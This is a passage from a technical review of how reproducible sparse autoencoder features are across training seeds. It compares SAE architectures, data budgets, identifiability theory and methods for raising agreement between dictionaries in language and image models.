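| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

With about the same number of active latents, ReLU autoencoders have almost no unstable latents, while about 10% of latents are unstable in TopK autoencoders. But TopK autoencoders reconstruct the activations better. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction.

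The trade-off doesn't account for the whole difference. ReLU with 91 active latents and TopK with 32 have almost the same explained variance, but ReLU is far more stable. Its explanation of each token is longer, however, because it uses nearly three times as many active latents. At the same explained variance of 0.902, JumpReLU has a third as many unstable latents as TopK and only slightly more active ones. On this evidence, a researcher who needs good reconstruction on GPT-2 would do better with JumpReLU than with TopK.

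BatchTopK's results are nearly identical to TopK's. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the instability comes from fixing the number of active latents, whether per token or across a whole batch. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several values of $k$, is more stable than either.

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs were more reproducible across seeds than TopK SAEs on GPT-2, and saw the same advantage in Gated SAEs, which also use an L1 penalty. They point out that the SAE loss has many local optima, so different starting weights can lead to different solutions, and that TopK may make this worse because it is discontinuous. With k = 64, a tiny change in score can move a latent from 65th place to 64th and switch it fully on. Two runs that differ slightly early in training could then train different latents on the same token.

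### When TopK agrees better

Other studies rank the two types the other way round. Song and colleagues reached an average PW-MCC of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, above their standard ReLU SAEs. Choi and colleagues often found TopK ahead on image models. These are their average decoder similarities on DINOv2, with ReLU first and TopK second:

| Latents | About 32 active | About 64 active | About 128 active |
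|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| 6,144 | 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.75 / 0.73 |

The score of 0.80 is in itself compatible with the GPT-2 results. In the 96-run study, a TopK latent had about a 75% chance of a match in another run. If matched latents averaged a similarity of 0.92 and unmatched ones 0.40, the overall average would be 0.79. So a PW-MCC of 0.80 and a stable share of about half could describe very similar SAEs.

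The reversed ranking is harder to explain, and the choice of metric probably did not cause it. If the similarities are positive, their average equals the area under the curve of the share of latents matched against the threshold. A type of SAE with a higher matched share at every threshold therefore has a higher average similarity. ReLU ranked first at every threshold that Gerasimov and colleagues tried, so it would probably have ranked first on average similarity too.

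The choice of model matters more. On the two language models that Choi and colleagues tested, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, their published averages imply a similarity of about 0.84 for ReLU and 0.76 for TopK. So within one study, using one metric, ReLU scored higher on language and TopK usually scored higher on images. BatchTopK matched TopK on the language models but averaged 0.56 on CLIP, compared with 0.67 for TopK.

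Sparsity also affects the ranking. On DINOv2, TopK's lead was largest with about 32 active latents, but by 128 TopK had fallen behind. A comparison at only one sparsity level could therefore show TopK either ahead or behind.

Third, the studies differ in how carefully they tuned their ReLU SAEs, which need a suitable L1 coefficient to reach a target sparsity. Choi and colleagues considered ReLU settings within 15% of the target sparsity and picked the one with the highest product of cross-seed agreement and usable latents (those neither dead nor duplicated). This selection favours ReLU, so it may somewhat inflate ReLU's lead on language models, and it makes ReLU's losses on image models more convincing.

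Duplicates can also raise an agreement score, because a feature with several copies is easier to match. In one variant of their method, Choi and colleagues removed near-copies at a similarity threshold of 0.6. This eliminated 29% of the latents on Pythia and lowered average agreement from 0.84 to 0.79. Their averages imply that roughly a tenth of the ReLU latents on language models were dead or duplicated, which could explain part of ReLU's lead on those models but probably not all of it.

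How often each feature occurs may also matter. Choi and colleagues planted 12,288 features in a 768-dimensional space and made the feature of rank $r$ fire with probability proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, so a higher $\beta$ makes the frequencies more unequal. At $\beta = 0.5$, agreement across seeds was 0.39 for ReLU and 0.25 for TopK. At $\beta = 1$, it was 0.18 for ReLU, barely above the chance level of 0.16, and 0.36 for TopK. Changing only the data therefore changed which architecture agreed more across seeds. This doesn't straightforwardly explain the results on real models, because word frequencies in language are also very unequal, yet ReLU does well on those models.

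None of this resolves the disagreement over Pythia-160M, where Song and colleagues found higher agreement with TopK and Choi and colleagues found higher agreement with ReLU. Different L1 coefficients or numbers of dead latents could explain the conflict, and the two groups could check by scoring each other's SAEs. For language models, the evidence on balance favours ReLU, since three groups found that it gave higher agreement on GPT-2 or Pythia with sparsity at least roughly matched. There is no comparable evidence for ReLU on image models.

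### Longer training and more data

Training for longer improves agreement up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the share of stable latents was still rising at the end, but at a slowing rate. Undertraining therefore explains only some of the disagreement between seeds.

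Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared short runs with a long one instead of comparing seeds. They streamed web text through a language model and trained SAEs on 1%, 5%, 10% or all of the resulting activations, which gave budgets of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. They then counted the latents in each smaller run that matched the 500-million-token SAE, using the strict rule of Paulo and Belrose, which requires encoder and decoder vectors to match at 0.7:

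| Model and SAE type | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Reconstruction converged much sooner than the individual features. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of its ability to predict the next token the language model kept when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. For BatchTopK on Gemma, the 5-million-token SAEs were on average only 0.7 percentage points below the 500-million-token SAEs, even though just 2.2% of latents had a strict match in the paper's matching test. A researcher who stops training when reconstruction levels off may therefore stop long before the features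 have settled.

Many of the missing features were partly formed. For BatchTopK on Qwen3-8B, 18% of latents matched at a threshold of 0.7 after 50 million tokens, but 49% matched at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3. In these shorter runs, many latents lie between the high and low clusters that Paulo and Belrose found, so the percentages depend heavily on the threshold.

The comparison lacks a baseline. Even two SAEs trained on all 500 million tokens would not agree completely if they had different seeds. A score of 29% would be close to the best a shorter run could achieve if those two SAEs shared only 40% of their latents, but poor if they shared 90%. Training a second SAE on 500 million tokens with a new seed would provide the baseline.

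It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from the data and how much from the number of training steps. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of optimisation steps fixed across budgets, but also that they used each selected activation once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000, so the two statements can't both be true of the same runs. If each activation was used once, the smallest runs would have ended before the sparsity setting was fully phased in, which took 5,000 steps.

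The ReLU and BatchTopK rows aren't a fair comparison of architectures either. BatchTopK had 80 or 160 active latents per token, while the Gemma ReLU SAE with the weakest L1 penalty had about 1,300.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the data grow, a run on a fixed fraction of them will learn the same dictionary as a run on all of them. The proof needs four conditions:

- Both runs have the same underlying objective.
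- Both samples are large enough for the measured loss to approach the true loss.
- Training finds the best solution.
- All the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order.

More data can help with the second condition but can't guarantee the last two. The 8% plateau in GPT-2 suggests that at least one of those two fails for some latents, since the SAEs were trained on the same data with the same objective and still disagreed after 10 billion tokens.

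### Changing the text

There is much less evidence on the effect of changing the training text. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Cho and colleagues, who argue that outside text can be partly unlike anything the language model was trained on, and who report that SAEs trained on text generated by the model itself agreed better across seeds. This result compares seeds on the same corpus, so it doesn't show how many features would reappear in an SAE trained on a different one.

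Differences in the text used to train SAEs also complicate comparisons between language models. Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on the Pile, their GPT-2 SAEs on OpenWebText and their Llama SAEs on RedPajama, so some of the difference in agreement between those models could come from the text. The text could also explain some of the gap between their Pythia results and those of Gerasimov and colleagues, who used FineWeb.

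Ghosh and colleagues changed which activations the SAE was trained on while keeping the text source the same. Besides random samples, they used farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens on Gemma, the chosen activations were 29% longer on average than those in the full stream. SAEs trained on them reconstructed less well, but their automatic explanations scored higher in 79% of matched comparisons. These differences suggest that the choice of data changes what the latents learn, but the effect on agreement is unknown because Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how many features the SAEs trained on the two kinds of sample shared.

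A proper test of how much the training text matters would involve training SAEs with several seeds on each of two corpora. Any effect of the text would show up as lower agreement between SAEs trained on different corpora than between SAEs trained on the same one. The features least likely to reproduce across corpora are probably those common in one and rare in the other, such as features for legal citations or a particular programming language.

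### The trap of a shared seed

Researchers who change one setting often keep the seed fixed, which is good practice in most computing experiments because it reduces noise. In a study of agreement, it also removes the variation the study is meant to measure. Two SAEs of the same size with the same seed agree perfectly before training, and training may not erase all of that agreement. Paulo and Belrose raised this concern about Gemma Scope.

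The numbering of latents can reveal a shared seed, because independent runs should store the same feature in unrelated positions. If a one-to-one matching between two dictionaries is effectively random in this respect, each of the $n$ latents has a $1/n$ chance of a partner with the same number. The expected number of such pairs is

$$n \times \frac{1}{n} = 1$$

whatever the size of the dictionary. Finding hundreds of matched pairs with identical numbers would be almost conclusive evidence of a shared start.

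The comparisons by Ghosh and colleagues appear to have this problem. They give three example pairs from the ReLU SAEs trained on Gemma with 5 million and 500 million tokens. Latent 2782 matches latent 2782, latent 1507 matches latent 1507, and latent 411 matches latent 2629. With at least 16,384 latents in each dictionary, the probability that two of three pairs would have identical numbers by chance is at most

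$$3 \times \left(\frac{1}{16{,}384}\right)^2 \approx 10^{-8}$$

These two SAEs therefore almost certainly started from the same weights. The SAEs in each of the study's other comparisons probably also shared starting weights, since they used the same training framework.

The 2782 pair, whose similarity was below 0.2, also shows that latents with the same number can represent different features. In the shorter run, the latent's explanation was about the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while in the longer run it was about mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. The matching procedure could still pair the two, perhaps because they kept a trace of their common starting direction.

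After only 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents on Gemma, although the average decoder similarity was 0.45. Ghosh and colleagues interpret this as recognisable counterparts emerging before the features are strongly aligned. A shared start could also help explain the agreement, because some of those counterparts may be latents that began as copies of each other.

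The rise from 2% to 29% is still informative, because all three budgets presumably had the same advantage and a shared start alone wouldn't make agreement grow with data. But the percentages are probably higher than they would be for independent runs, which might also improve more slowly.

A researcher can separate the effect of a setting from that of the seed by training SAEs with several seeds at each setting and leaving out pairs that share a seed. Three seeds at each of two settings give six pairs within settings and six usable pairs between them. Chemists compare accordance with concordance in the same way, using laboratories instead of settings. If SAEs with $k = 32$ agree with SAEs with $k = 64$ as well as SAEs within either group agree with each other, then changing $k$ has no detectable effect on which features appear beyond that of changing the seed.

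## Working out why a feature did not come back

A latent in one SAE may lack a match in another because the second SAE failed to capture the feature's information, or because it represents that information with latents that point in other directions. Retraining has lost information only in the first case. In the second, the original latent belonged to one of several possible ways to divide up the same activations.

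### What the missing features are like

In the 96-seed study of GPT-2, unstable latents fired less than half as often as stable ones, and many responded to spelling. Gerasimov and colleagues counted keywords in the automatic explanations that scored above 0.7. "Substring" appeared in 39% of explanations for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. For example, one unstable latent fired on words beginning with "Tor", and one stable latent fired on "no longer" and similar negations. After receiving 100 explanations with labels that did not name the two groups, GPT-5 sorted 100 new explanations into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy.

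A spelling-based explanation still doesn't show that a latent is unstable, because there are many more stable latents than unstable ones. The paper's counts imply that about 740 stable latents had "substring" explanations, compared with about 400 unstable ones.

Unstable latents also matter less to the SAE's output. To test this, Gerasimov and colleagues set the activations of N randomly chosen stable latents to zero and measured how much explained variance fell. They did the same with 4N unstable latents, to make up for their lower firing rate. They then fed the masked reconstructions into GPT-2 in place of the real activations and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. They repeated each draw ten times.

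Masking the unstable latents changed explained variance only slightly, while masking the stable ones lowered it much more. Next-token prediction followed the same pattern. Unstable latents fire less often, but the test masked four times as many of them, so going by average firing rates, they fire about 1.6 times as often in total as the masked stable ones. But the test averages over all tokens, so it could miss a latent that matters a great deal on a few of them.

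Some features that do not come back still have clear explanations. Paulo and Belrose found one latent whose explanation was about definite articles and other words common in legal and formal language, with a detection score of 0.91. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.27 and a vague explanation about punctuation and short connecting words, which scored 0.46. They chose this pair for the gap between the scores, and it shows only that one other SAE lacked the latent. When they compared nine SAEs, they found that scores rose on average with the number of SAEs that shared a latent, but a significant fraction of the latents that appeared in only one SAE also had high-scoring explanations.

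The GPT-2 results are consistent with this. Roughly 64% of unstable latents had explanations scoring above 0.7, compared with 77% of stable ones, so a good explanation is weak evidence that a feature will return. Perfect scores separated the groups better, since they were 4.5 times as common among stable latents.

### Local optima and rare features

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the non-convex SAE loss. These explain how two runs can end up with different dictionaries, but not why about half the latents return in nearly every run. The masking result suggests part of the answer. If a latent contributes little to reconstruction, the loss barely changes when training learns something else in its place, so the starting weights have more influence over what the latent becomes.

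Rare features are especially prone to this, because training gives them few latents. Song and colleagues planted 800 features in ten equal groups, with the most common group occurring ten times as often as the rarest, and trained an SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents each group received grew faster than its frequency, roughly as the frequency to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 latents for its 80 features and the rarest gets about two. Different runs can easily use those few latents for different features in the group.

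### When the data determine the dictionary

Even perfect training would give different results if several dictionaries fitted the activations equally well. A model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters, here up to the order and scale of the decoder vectors. Theorems on sparse dictionary learning give conditions that guarantee identifiability.

Song and colleagues adapt one by Hillar and Sommer. It assumes that every activation is an exact weighted sum of at most $k$ features from a dictionary $A$, and that two different sparse combinations never give the same activation:

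$$A f = A f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \quad \text{whenever } f \text{ and } f' \text{ each have at most } k \text{ non-zero entries}$$

This is the spark condition. It requires any $2k$ of the decoder vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The data must also contain enough different combinations of features. For $n$ features, the theorem guarantees that a suitable set of examples exists with size

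$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

The number of examples the theorem shows to be sufficient is 940,800 for 16 features with three active, and about $10^{363}$ for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active. That many aren't always necessary. In Song and colleagues' own synthetic test with 16 features, TopK SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly from 50,000 examples. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether real SAEs have enough data.

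Real activations may violate several of the conditions. TopK SAEs on GPT-2 leave about a tenth of the variance unexplained, so their reconstructions aren't exact. The number of active features probably also varies from token to token. Song and colleagues note that researchers can estimate reconstruction error and check whether encoding a reconstruction returns the activations that produced it. But nobody can check from a finite sample whether the data contain the required combinations, because that depends on the unknown true features.

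Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a version that tolerates some error. Take the latents that fire on either of two randomly chosen tokens. For any activations $z$ of those latents, with $D$ for the dictionary, they require

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

with a small $\delta$. In other words, latents that occur on the same pair of tokens must have nearly perpendicular decoder vectors. Activation strengths must also vary enough, and features must occur in sufficiently varied combinations. In particular, for every feature there must be pairs of tokens that share that feature and nothing else. Language can easily break this last condition. If a feature for the word "lion" always occurs with a feature for words starting with L, any two tokens that share the first also share the second.

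A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee that the same latents will fire. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. They also found this problem in practice, in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with 40 latents active per token. After one-to-one matching, the decoder vectors had an average absolute similarity of 0.81, but the sets of latents active on a token had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.40, or about 23 of the 40 latents in common. A feature may therefore be present in the second dictionary and still not fire where a researcher expects it.

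Nelson and colleagues also tried to separate failures of training from failures of identifiability. On synthetic data, changes to the encoder and the loss raised the average similarity between dictionaries from 0.61 to 0.999. On Pythia, the same changes improved reconstruction but left similarity at 0.80, slightly below ordinary TopK. They conclude that the main remaining barrier is optimisation. But Pythia's activations may not be sparse sums of features from one fixed dictionary, in which case better optimisation wouldn't produce a unique dictionary.

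### Different axes in the same subspace

Two SAEs might also represent the same region of activation space with different axes. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of this in the decoder vectors of their unstable latents.

They first measured effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors occupies. With $\sigma_i$ for the singular values of the matrix of decoder vectors, which measure its spread along perpendicular directions, the formula is

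$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The effective rank is $m$ if the vectors spread equally along $m$ directions and not at all along any others. For sets of equal size, unstable latents had an effective rank of about 500, or 65% of the 768 available dimensions, and stable latents had an effective rank of about 620, or 81%.

They then tested whether the unstable latents in different runs occupy the same region. A linear classifier given only a latent's decoder vector partly predicted whether the latent was unstable, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of about 0.7. It worked almost as well on another run's dictionary. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also captured nearly as much of another run's unstable latents as the second run's own main directions did.

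These results show that unstable latents aren't scattered at random. But 500 dimensions is still about two thirds of the space, and two SAEs could each have 1,600 latents in the same 500 dimensions and still learn different features.

To test whether shared subspaces could cause instability, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic model with known features:

1. They created 80 generic features, each with its own direction in a 32-dimensional space.
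2. They created 20 more features as combinations of the same two directions, so that all 20 lie in a single plane.
3. They made each activation by choosing eight of the 100 features and adding them together.
4. They trained TopK SAEs on these activations with several seeds.

The generic features returned in nearly every run and closely matched the planted directions. The features in the plane returned only about 25% of the time and matched the planted directions less well. But the subspaces the SAEs learned for them were more alike across seeds than random subspaces would be. The two groups of features differed in the same way at other subspace dimensions and sparsity levels.

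The spark condition explains why the plane is a problem for the SAE. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so different combinations of the 20 features can produce the same activation. The activation alone therefore doesn't determine which features were present.

Rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation for the 25%, however. At a threshold of 0.7, a latent matches anything within about 46° on either side, which covers a quarter of the circle. If another SAE had 20 latents scattered around the plane, the chance that all of them would miss that quarter is

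$$0.747^{20} \approx 0.003$$

Latents that had only rotated would therefore match more than 99% of the time. The learned latents must differ in some other way, perhaps because they mix the plane with directions outside it or because few of them lie in it. Rotation is a more plausible cause in larger subspaces, since the chance of a match falls to about 15% with 20 random directions in ten dimensions instead of two.

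The planted features were still partly recoverable from the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues took examples on which exactly one unstable latent fired and subtracted the other latents' contributions. They then clustered the remainders, and the cluster centres were closer to the planted features than the SAE's latents were. The method requires knowing how many features lie in the plane, which nobody knows for a real model. Putting the recovered directions back into the SAE and retraining the encoder also did not improve explained variance.

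The model shows that features in a shared low-dimensional subspace are enough to produce unstable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues say it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real language model arises this way.

### Concepts that curve

Some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts whose values form a curve or surface, called a manifold, in a model's activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the days of the week form a ring. Moving an activation from the centre of the "Wednesday" cluster towards the "Thursday" cluster changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this shape.

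An SAE can represent a manifold in two main ways. A small group of latents can span the subspace that contains it, with the whole group firing at every point, or each latent can cover one stretch of the manifold. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs trained on Llama did something in between, which they call dilution, spreading each manifold over more latents than its dimensions required. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents for the final digit, which fired for one year in each decade, and others for the decade.

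Many different sets of tiles can cover the same manifold equally well. Bhalla and colleagues argue that we should therefore expect seeds to disagree, although their main experiments don't compare seeds. In their synthetic tests, allowing more active latents pushed SAEs further into dilution, which fits the usual finding that agreement falls as $k$ rises.

Latents can still match across runs when the tiles shift. Suppose seven latents divide a flat ring evenly in one run, and another run shifts them all by half a tile. The nearest latents are then 26° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.90. The usual rule would count them as the same feature, even if one represents Tuesday and the other the boundary between Tuesday and Wednesday. The match would disappear only if the manifold had more dimensions or the runs divided it on different principles, such as by decade in one and by final digit in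 the other.

Comparing directions also fails to show which latents belong to the same manifold. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant latents for each of colours, days and temperature, and tested whether different measures could sort the nine into their groups. Decoder similarity didn't separate them, but measures of which latents fired together did. The clearest results came from conditional co-activation, the probability that one latent fires when another does, and from an Ising model, which estimates how strongly two latents influence each other after accounting for how often each fires. A strong negative link is also evidence that two latents belong together, since latents that cover different parts of a ring rarely fire at the same time. The test covered only nine latents, but it suggests that researchers should compare when latents fire to find those related to a missing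 feature.

### Crowding by near neighbours

In TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M with three seeds, Lim and colleagues found that crowded latents were more likely to return than isolated ones. They defined a latent's crowding as its average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They had expected crowded latents to be less stable, because training could choose any of several similar directions.

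Crowding was also the best single predictor of stability among the six properties they tested. Ranking latents by crowding placed a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing rate. Combining all six properties gave 87%. Crowding remained the best single predictor on GPT-2, at 70%.

A crowded latent has more chances to match a nearby latent that represents a different feature, so Lim and colleagues compared when the matched latents fired. Stable latents and their matches had a median activation correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had a median of at most 0.03. The correlation was highest in the most crowded regions. These matches therefore appear to be genuine, at least in terms of which tokens activate them.

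The check covers only latents that had a match, so rotation could still explain why others had none. But the crowding result makes one version of the subspace explanation less likely. Lim and colleagues found that unstable latents tend to be isolated, and they should have close neighbours if they were packed tightly into small subspaces. Both results could hold if stable latents form tight local groups while unstable ones are spread thinly over several hundred dimensions.

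Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that get several latents in every run, while isolated latents may be accidents of initialisation. Isolation is therefore a warning sign that a feature may not come back, but their evidence is correlational and doesn't show that isolation is the cause.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting can also occur between two SAEs of the same size, if the first has a single broad latent where the second has several specific ones. A split into three perpendicular latents would make the broad latent seem missing, even though the second SAE covers all of its inputs.

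Some indirect evidence suggests that splitting contributes to disagreement. Paulo and Belrose cite a benchmark in which TopK and JumpReLU latents split more than ReLU latents, and ReLU SAEs usually agree better across seeds on language models. But these studies don't measure how many missing matches come from splits.

Absorption occurs when a specific latent takes over part of a broader latent's function. An SAE may have one latent for words starting with L and another for "lion". If the "lion" latent's decoder vector also includes the direction for "starts with L", the broad latent isn't needed for "lion" and stops firing on it. This exception is missing from the broad latent's explanation.

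If runs absorb different words, their broad latents would fire on different tokens, but the decoder vectors could still point the same way and count as a match. The specific latents would change direction more. If the "lion" direction and the L direction are perpendicular and equally strong, a latent that combines them has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, to one for "lion" alone, which is barely above the usual threshold.

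Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of disagreement between seeds. Absorption reportedly gets worse with fewer active latents and with longer training, but in their experiments both changes improved agreement. Only the effect of dictionary size fit the absorption explanation, since larger dictionaries had more absorption and agreed less. They also found no absorption in their own SAEs, but those SAEs used feedforward outputs, and the available test was designed mainly for the residual stream. The question is more open for residual-stream SAEs such as those on GPT-2, where 28% of explanations for unstable latents contained the word "starting".

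### Diagnosing a missing feature

A researcher can combine these tests to find out why a particular latent in SAE 1 has no match in SAE 2.

1. Count how often the latent fires on new text. If it's dead, the missing match says nothing about the language model. In one of Lim and colleagues' settings, with 256 latents active per token, 69% of latents were dead.
2. Train both SAEs for longer, or compare saved checkpoints. If the latent's best similarity in SAE 2 is still rising, the feature is probably undertrained.
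3. Add the latent to SAE 2 and measure the reconstruction error on tokens where it fires, as in SAE stitching. If the error falls, SAE 2 was reconstructing less than half of the latent's contribution, and the feature is at least partly absent. If the error rises, SAE 2 already holds most of the information in other latents.
4. In that second case, look for latents in SAE 2 that fire on the same tokens. A single latent with a high activation correlation is probably the same feature, and the matching rule was too strict. Several latents that each cover a different part of the original's tokens indicate a split.
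5. If several latents fire together on those tokens and none of them tracks the original alone, project the original's decoder vector onto the subspace that they span. The feature has probably rotated if a few latents capture most of the vector's squared length. Five random directions in 768 dimensions would capture less than 1% on average. The researcher should choose the group by when its members fire, because picking the latents with the most similar directions would inflate the result.

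These diagnoses can overlap, since a rare feature may be both undertrained and split. They apply only to this pair of runs. Repeating steps 3 to 5 with a third SAE would show whether the feature is often absent or SAE 2 was unusual.

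## Training dictionaries that agree more, and checking that they are not wrong together

Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations about equally well, so most attempts to raise agreement narrow the range of dictionaries that training might produce. Some add a penalty or a constraint to each run, and others combine the results of several runs.

### Penalising large weights

Weight regularisation is the simplest change. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added the squared size of the SAE's weights to the loss of TopK SAEs:

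$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_w\big(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert_2^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert_2^2\big)$$

If every decoder vector has length one, the last term is constant, so the penalty acts only on the encoder. If a latent does little for the reconstruction, its encoder weights add more to the penalty than they remove from the reconstruction error, so they shrink towards zero.

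The experiment used SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-70M with three seeds. Under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which compares both encoder and decoder vectors, the shared fraction of surviving latents rose from under 2% to about 35%. The average similarity between a surviving latent and its nearest neighbour in another run rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7.

The penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. At $k = 40$, only 1,699 survived, and the 35% of those that were shared come to about 600 latents. Without the penalty, the shared 2% of 16,384 would be about 330. The shared fraction therefore rose more than tenfold, but the number of shared latents may only have doubled.

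Smaller dictionaries often agree better even without a penalty. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one. Their unpenalised SAEs were also an unusually weak baseline. The average best similarity was 0.32, compared with about 0.19 for random directions in a space of this size, which suggests that most latents had hardly converged. The penalty might improve agreement much less in SAEs that already agree fairly well.

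### Identifiable SAEs

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to the TopK SAE, which they call an identifiable SAE (iSAE):

- **Bidirectional latents.** The SAE keeps the $k$ scores that are largest in absolute value. Activations can then be negative, and one latent can cover both a direction and its opposite.
- **A penalty on overlap.** Training discourages similar decoder vectors among latents that are likely to fire together.
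- **A multistep encoder.** The encoder calculates the activations five times, and each pass takes account of the latents that the previous pass chose.

For the overlap penalty, they take the set $S$ of the $2k$ latents with the largest absolute scores on a token. The penalty can be written as

$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\substack{i,j \in S \\ i \ne j}} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2$$

The overlap is zero when all the decoder vectors in the set are perpendicular. At $k = 40$, the set has 80 latents, and random directions in 768 dimensions would give an overlap of about $79/768$, or 0.10. On Pythia-160M, the penalty reduced the overlap from 0.18 to 0.11, removing nearly all of the excess over chance.

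However, most of the gain in agreement came from the bidirectional latents. On their own, they raised the average similarity of matched decoder vectors from 0.81 to 0.87, and the overlap between the sets of latents that fired from 0.40 to 0.63. Adding the penalty lowered these figures to 0.86 and 0.53, and adding the multistep encoder as well lowered them to 0.80 and 0.38.

Reconstruction showed the opposite pattern, with a squared error of 0.166 for TopK, 0.177 with bidirectional latents, 0.179 with the penalty and 0.148 with the multistep encoder. No version beat TopK on both reconstruction and dictionary similarity, on either Pythia or the image model DINOv2. Bidirectional latents are also harder to name, because one latent may represent two opposite patterns.

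### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

An ordinary encoder calculates all the activations in a single pass, without searching for the combination of latents that would reconstruct the vector best. Choi and colleagues measured the effect of this on synthetic data with 3,072 planted features. A ReLU SAE learned the planted directions almost perfectly, with an average similarity of 0.98, but its activations had a correlation of only 0.83 with the true feature strengths. When they kept the dictionary fixed and solved for the best activations on each example, the correlation rose to 0.98.

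Their hypothesis is that these inaccurate activations also mislead the decoder during training, and in different ways in different runs. Their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), therefore has no encoder. Each training step has three stages:

1. For each activation vector, find the non-negative activations that minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty:

$$\min_{a \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\,a - b_{\text{dec}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

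2. Keep the latents chosen in this way, but recalculate their strengths without the penalty, which makes them too small.
3. Hold those strengths fixed and update the decoder, with an extra penalty when two latents that fired together have very similar directions.

The later stages are essential. On Pythia-160M, the first stage alone gave an average decoder similarity of 0.29, and 9,767 of the 12,288 latents died. Recalculating the strengths raised the similarity to 0.84 but left about 3,200 near-duplicates, which inflate that figure. The full method removed them and reached a similarity of 0.81.

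Across four language and image models, ConSDL's dictionary agreement was 17.6% higher than the average of six other types of SAE, and its activation agreement was 35.9% higher. Those averages include some weak competitors. ConSDL's gains over the best competitor on each measure were 1.9% and 13.3%. On Pythia-160M, its dictionary agreement was slightly below the best competitor's, and its activation agreement was only 1% higher than that of an ordinary ReLU SAE.

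ConSDL's reconstruction was about as good as the other methods', so its main drawback is computing time. With the largest dictionaries on Pythia, it took ten times as long as TopK to train on each token and 22 times as long to process each token after training. Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models, so it is unknown whether the gains carry over to models with billions of parameters.

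### Anchoring and ordering the latents

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in *Archetypal SAE* (2025), restrict where a decoder vector can point. Training first groups the activations into clusters with centres $c_j$, then builds each decoder vector as a weighted average of those centres:

$$d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j, \qquad w_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

This restriction keeps latents out of regions that the data never occupy. According to Nelson and colleagues, Fel and colleagues found that it improved agreement between dictionaries. But the original tests used image models. Gerasimov and colleagues later tried the method on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction, and Choi and colleagues could not get results stable enough to include it in their comparison. If every run uses the same cluster centres, the runs share part of their starting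 point, so a fair test of agreement would recalculate the centres for each seed.

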